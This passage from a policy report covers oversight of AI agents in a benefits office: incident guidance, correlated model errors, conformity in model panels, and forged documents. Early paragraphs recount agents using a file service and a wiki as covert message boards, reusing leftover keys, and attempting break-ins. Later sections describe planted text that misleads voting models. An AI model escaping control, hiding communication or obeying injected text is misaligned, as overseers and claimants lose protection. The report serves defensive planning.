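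Several of the technical controls recommended by NIST, NSA and CISA would have been relevant to the summer's incidents. The agencies advise organisations to confine communication between agents to intended channels, send any necessary network access through a monitored gateway and, where possible, use each computing environment only once. In those incidents, OpenAI's agents had turned a file service and a public wiki into message boards, and one agent had used keys left over from earlier activity. The agencies also tell organisations to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit configuration mistakes.

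Preparation includes drills, severity scores, outside auditors, and a channel for affected outsiders to report problems. Organisations should also set criteria for near-misses, events that could foreseeably have become incidents. Johnson adds that the guide recommends involving senior executives in decisions to pause or restart a project, after they have been briefed on the risks. He reads the guide as warning against relying only on AI monitors, but the passage he quotes is about testing the controls, for which the agencies recommend both people and AI.

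A public office that uses the guide needs to be careful with its definition of a control incident. Under that definition, an incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take, and those actions breach the operator's rules or safeguards. NIST, NSA and CISA count an action caused by prompt injection as instructed, so they don't treat prompt injection as the primary cause of a control incident. The NSA announcement describes control incidents more loosely, as significant actions outside the user's intent, which could include actions caused by prompt injection.

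The distinction helps to assign causes, but staff can't make it when an alarm first sounds. If the correspondence agent sends a file to a stranger, they may need days to find out whether a letter contained a planted instruction. Whatever the cause, they have to cancel credentials, preserve evidence and warn the claimant before they know the answer. An accidental misreading of a rent figure also corrupts the record, but it may not meet the definition of either a control incident or an attack. NIST has planned separate work on attacks against AI systems and on misuse and malfunction, so a public office will need its own procedure that covers both.

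Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the guide also leaves the people and organisations that agents harm dangerously exposed. The guide calls for a reporting channel and coordination with affected parties, but it is voluntary and written mainly for the organisation running the agent. A victim may not know whom to contact. The US Department of Education heard about the attempted break-in from outside researchers 100 days later. Johnson reports that many researchers at AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer.

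A victim usually has only its own logs, not the agent's instructions, reasoning or messages to other agents. In a self-assessment written from the victim's position, the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, asks whether an organisation's plan covers a breach caused by a supplier's internal test, including whom to call, what evidence to request and what it owes its customers. The institute also asks whether the organisation could prove that nobody had tampered with its files, or could say only that it had found no sign of tampering. Without that proof, a benefits office would have to ask claimants to check their records instead of telling them the records are correct.

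The self-assessment also notes that a commercial AI model might refuse to process evidence from an attack, in which case the organisation would need another model under its own control. A public office can require its suppliers by contract to preserve logs and hand them over quickly after an incident, but it has no such contract with the owner of an unknown agent that arrives through the public website.

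## Using several AI systems for one task

An office can give the same task to several AI systems instead of having a monitor watch one. One system can then take over if another stops, or reveal another's mistake. How much this redundancy helps depends on how the office combines the systems and how often they fail together.

### Four ways to combine systems

| Arrangement | Example in the benefits office | Mainly protects | Main drawback |
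|---|---|---|---|
| Spare | A second intake model takes over if the usual one stops | Availability | It repeats mistakes instead of catching them |
| Majority vote | Three models decide separately whether a claim qualifies, and a program counts the votes | Integrity | Three systems read every file |
| Checker with a veto | One model drafts a letter and another can stop it | Integrity and confidentiality | It also stops correct letters |
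| Alarm on any disagreement | Three models decide separately, and a clerk takes over unless all agree | Integrity | Delay, and more work for clerks |

A backup system is useful only if it keeps running when the main system fails. If two systems are each down 1% of the time for unrelated reasons, both are down at the same time 0.01% of the time. If half of each system's downtime comes from a cloud service they share, that figure rises to about 0.5%, fifty times as much. A document that crashes the main system may also crash the backup, which will receive the same document next.

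*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two disagreement alarms used in conventional software. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the wing flaps and slats, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much for too long. On railways around Gothenburg, signals turned red if two programs disagreed. Both designs had a safe fallback, because the crew could land without the system and trains could wait. A benefits office has no equally safe fallback, because a tenant may miss the rent if the office holds a payment until a clerk is free.

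### What a vote gains

Suppose three systems vote on whether a claim qualifies, each is wrong on 5% of claims, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong if at least two systems are wrong. For an error rate p, the probability of this is 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³, which is 0.73% at p = 5%.

Now suppose a fifth of each system's errors come from one shared cause, such as an ambiguous benefit rule that every model applies incorrectly. All three systems are then wrong together on 1% of claims. Each system also errs separately on about 4% of the remaining claims, which keeps its total error rate at 5%. These separate errors produce a wrong majority on a further 0.5% of claims. The majority is therefore wrong on about 1.5% of claims, twice the rate for independent systems.

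The same assumptions give the following results for 10,000 claims, if clerks correctly decide every claim they receive.

| Arrangement | Wrong decisions, independent errors | Wrong decisions, a fifth of errors shared | Claims sent to a clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system | 500 | 500 | None |
| Majority of three | 73 | 147 | None |
| One system and a checker | 25 | 116 | 770 to 950 |
| Alarm on any disagreement among three | 1 | 101 | 1,150 to 1,425 |

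The shared cause produces 100 wrong decisions in every arrangement, and adding more systems would not remove them. It weakens the disagreement alarm most, which would be almost perfect if errors were independent. An office that assumed independence would expect one undetected error per 8,000 claims but get about one per 100.

These figures apply to yes-or-no decisions, where two wrong systems necessarily give the same answer. If the systems read a rent amount instead, two unrelated misreadings will usually produce different numbers, and the office will notice. If someone has falsified the amount in the document, the office gets no warning, because every system reads the false amount correctly and they all agree.

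### What extra systems can leak

Having several AI systems vote on a claim can protect integrity by correcting a wrong award, but it can harm confidentiality because each system could leak the claimant's file and a vote can't undo a leak. If each of three systems has an independent 1% chance of leaking the file, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99³, or 2.97%.

The risk can be much lower if no system can release the file alone. If a program sends a file out only when at least two of three models approve, and each wrongly approves 1% of the time, the chance of a wrongful release is 0.03% with independent errors, a hundredth of the previous figure. An office that wants several opinions should therefore give each model only the pages it needs and no means of sending them anywhere. Each additional supplier that receives those pages still adds some risk, because intruders could steal them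 from its computers.

### Whether separate systems fail separately

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption of independence with human programmers. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, without discussing the work with each other. In a million tests, 23 of the programs were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. More than one programmer made the same geometry mistake, overlooking one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

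*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Forty-eight of their programs passed the entry test. They failed together in 429 of a million tests, compared with 115 expected. Voting in groups of three still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and from 10,469 for the worst program to 419 for the worst group. Many shared failures came from computing the wrong kind of circle, a mistake that recurred across different agents and programming languages.

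Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. A vote among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote all five programs, the vote achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Rewording the instructions made almost no difference, so an office can't create real diversity by giving one model three sets of instructions.

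Models also share errors when they answer questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. In a set of 71 models, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% expected at random.

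The 60% figure is how often the two models gave the same answer on questions that both got wrong. It doesn't measure how often both are wrong, and it is separate from the shared-cause fraction, which was a fifth in the calculation above. In a yes-or-no decision, the equivalent figure would be 100% even if the errors were completely independent, because there is only one wrong answer. If two systems are each wrong 5% of the time, both are wrong on 0.25% of claims when their errors are independent and on 1.2% in the example with a shared cause, and the 60% figure is compatible with either rate.

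A more useful measure for predicting a vote is the correlation between errors, which is 0 if the models' errors are independent and 1 if the models always fail together. A group of n models with an average correlation of ρ is equivalent to about n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes. By this measure, the nine models in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

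*SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to check product labels, found a correlation of 0.53 between models from the same family and 0.34 between models from different families. If these correlations applied to the benefits office and all came from one shared cause, a majority vote among three systems that are each wrong on 5% of claims would be wrong on about 2.9% of claims if the systems came from one family, and 2.1% if they came from three. Mixing families would help, but the error rate would still be nearly three times the 0.73% for independent systems.

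Research has not settled whether better models make more varied errors. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite in programming, where stronger models failed less like the others. The first study counted matching wrong answers, whereas the second counted failures on the same tests. An agency therefore can't assume that buying the best model from each of three companies will give it three independent answers.

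A majority vote may also be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority was right 84.3% of the time and the best single model 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Models that failed on the same question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. However, some models were right less than 60% of the time, so the result is partly evidence against giving weak models an equal vote. In *SynthAVE*, by contrast, a panel of 21 did better than any of its members, even though it was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes.

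An agency can measure how often its systems fail together on its own claims, but confirming a very low rate requires a large test. To show with 95% confidence that all three systems are wrong together on fewer than one claim in 8,000, it would need to test about 24,000 claims with known answers and find no joint failure. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for software on which lives depend, no experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability required.

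### Agents that follow the majority

Even systems with different weaknesses stop being independent once they see each other's answers. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 models the same wrong answer from seven supposed participants. The models switched to the wrong answer 13.3% of the time when they answered directly and 6.7% when they reasoned first. For direct answers, the rate rose to 16.7% if the participants belonged to the model's own group and fell to 7.6% if they belonged to another. Even a meaningless label such as "Group Blue" had an effect.

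One correct dissenter greatly weakens the pressure on people to follow a wrong majority, but a correct answer from within the majority's group made little difference to the models. When the wrong majority came from the model's own group and the correct answer came from the other group, models followed the majority even more often, 21.4% of the time. An office that uses models from several suppliers should therefore hide which model gave which answer.

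That study used models whose weights are public, but *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found conformity in every leading model it tested. The models moved mainly towards answers close to their own, and ten participants often had no more influence than five. In a benefits office, a slightly inflated rent figure might therefore spread more easily than an absurd one.

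*Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026) shows how discussion between models can hide errors. Seven models from seven suppliers judged whether computer programs were correct, first separately and then after seeing the others' verdicts and reasons. On the 291 programs that could be compared throughout, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one round, while accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. Before the discussion, at least one model disagreed with two thirds of the panel's wrong verdicts. After three rounds, every wrong verdict was unanimous, so an alarm triggered by disagreement would have caught none of them.

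About 80% of the increase in unanimity still occurred when the models reconsidered without seeing one another's verdicts, so discussion was not the main cause. Shu therefore recommends checking the panel's answers before the models reconsider them. The 291 programs were also easier than average, because the comparison left out programs for which any model gave an unreadable answer, and these were often the disputed ones.

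*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) compared discussion with separate reflection in groups of three copies of the same small model. Discussion increased unanimous wrong answers by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points, depending on the model, and was only slightly more accurate than a vote on the first answers. After repeated rounds, the three copies provided little more than one independent opinion. *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example of how discussion can mislead a group. Seven agents initially favoured the right answer four to three, but settled confidently on the wrong one after exchanging a plausible explanation.

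In the legal reasoning tests of *L-MAD* (2026), reaching agreement through discussion generally worked better than separate voting for larger models, although separate voting worked much better for small ones. An office can use both methods if ordinary software saves every model's first answer before the models see each other's. If the discussion then changes the result, a clerk can compare the new answer with the original votes.

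### One hostile document

The tests of independence measured accidental errors, so a 0.73% error rate applies only to claims that were not selected to mislead the models. An attacker can test forged documents on the same commercial models and submit only one that misleads a majority. The chance of a wrong vote on that document may be close to 100%.

Three models that read the same tenancy agreement depend on the same source, even if they share no training data, supplier or computer. Planted text that works on a resistant model is likely to work on less resistant ones too, as it did in CAISI's competition. A convincing forgery can mislead even models that read it correctly. In Wang and Mannby's tests, strong models from two companies each accepted a version of the same forged notice in more than 95% of runs, so a vote between them would probably have approved it too.

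Planted text can also cause false alarms. If it misleads one model out of three, the other two outvote it in a majority vote, but a disagreement alarm sends the claim to a clerk. An attacker could therefore overload the clerks by triggering disagreement alarms, just as they could by triggering a monitor.

Giving each model different evidence can solve the problem of a shared document, which blind voting and mixed models do not. One model could read the rent in the tenancy agreement and another in a statement from the landlord, and a program could compare the figures. The attacker would then have to falsify both sources or get the landlord to cooperate. However, asking the landlord may reveal that the tenant has applied for benefits, so the office needs a legal basis for the request and should ask only for the rent.

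### Few suppliers, higher costs and shared responsibility

A government can buy from several companies and still depend on one service, such as the gateway through which Australia's GovAI offers its models. Two products may also run on the same language model or cloud service. An agency that wants redundancy should therefore require suppliers to disclose the model, cloud service and login system behind each product, and to announce changes to them. Otherwise an update could make two products depend on the same component without the agency noticing.

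Monoculture across agencies can affect the same person repeatedly. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been random. Some of those applicants were unsuitable, so error doesn't explain the whole difference. But if one agency's model misjudges a benefits claimant, other agencies' models could similarly make the same mistake, even if the agencies don't share their decisions.

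Agencies have a cost incentive to add cheap models, which can make a vote less accurate. Suppose a strong model is wrong on 1% of claims and two cheap models are wrong on 10% each. Even if their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on 1.18% of claims, because the cheap models outvote the strong one whenever both are wrong. If each cheap model costs a tenth as much as the strong one, the vote also costs 20% more than using the strong model alone. Staff time can cost more than the models. In the example of the disagreement alarm, up to 1,425 of 10,000 claims went to a clerk, which at ten minutes each is nearly 240 hours of work.

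A vote also makes it harder to decide who answers for a mistake. If two suppliers' models wrongly reject a claim and a third accepts it, each of those two suppliers can point out that its model couldn't have rejected the claim alone. The two models may also have given different reasons, and the claimant needs to know which to challenge on appeal. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that organisations set out legal accountability and ownership of risks in their policies. For a public office, this should mean a named official answers for the decision, whatever the vote. The office should save each model's first answer, its version and its reasons, and agree in its contracts how suppliers will help investigate joint errors.

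### When another model is the wrong check

The five countries' joint guidance recommends redundant agents that "validate each other's outputs". It recommends that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. This is reasonable protection against occasional errors, but the guidance doesn't specify how the agents should differ or whether they should answer before seeing each other's work. An office could follow it by having three copies of one model discuss a claim until they agree. The experiments on conformity suggest that such agreement would be weak evidence for the claim.

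Multi-agent approval could also weaken the human approval that follows it. A clerk who sees "approved by three agents" may look less closely than one who sees a single uncertain answer. The screen should therefore show any dissent and whether all three agents relied on the same evidence. The guidance's recommendation to check critical facts against several sources is better, because a second source can expose a forgery that every model would accept.

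The best check depends on what could be wrong.

| Question | Suitable check | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Has the claimant confirmed this bank account? | Database rule | Text in an uploaded document can't change the answer |
| Does the award follow from the rent, income and number of children? | Ordinary program | The calculation has one correct result |
| Is the tenancy agreement genuine? | A person who contacts the landlord | The landlord can supply evidence that the claimant didn't write |
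| Does this letter explain a gap in earnings? | A second model that hasn't seen the first answer, with a clerk for disagreements | The meaning matters, and no fixed rule covers every wording |

Shu tested a check of this kind by replacing one model's vote with the result of an ordinary test program. The test program ran only a fifth of the available tests, so it missed some errors. Using its result in the panel's first votes changed 8 of 2,037 results, all from wrong to right, though these involved only two of the judged programs. Using it after the models had discussed their verdicts changed none, because one vote can't overturn a nearly unanimous panel. An office should therefore let a failed database rule or calculation block a payment on its own, instead of counting it as one vote among several.

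A second model that reads the same page might catch errors that the rules miss, such as a rent misread as 1,900, which falls under the 2,000 limit. In the rebuilt benefits office, two models from different families could each read the tenancy agreement in a separate sandbox and fill in the same form. A program would compare the forms and send any difference to a clerk. The existing rules on bank accounts and payment limits would apply even when both models agreed.
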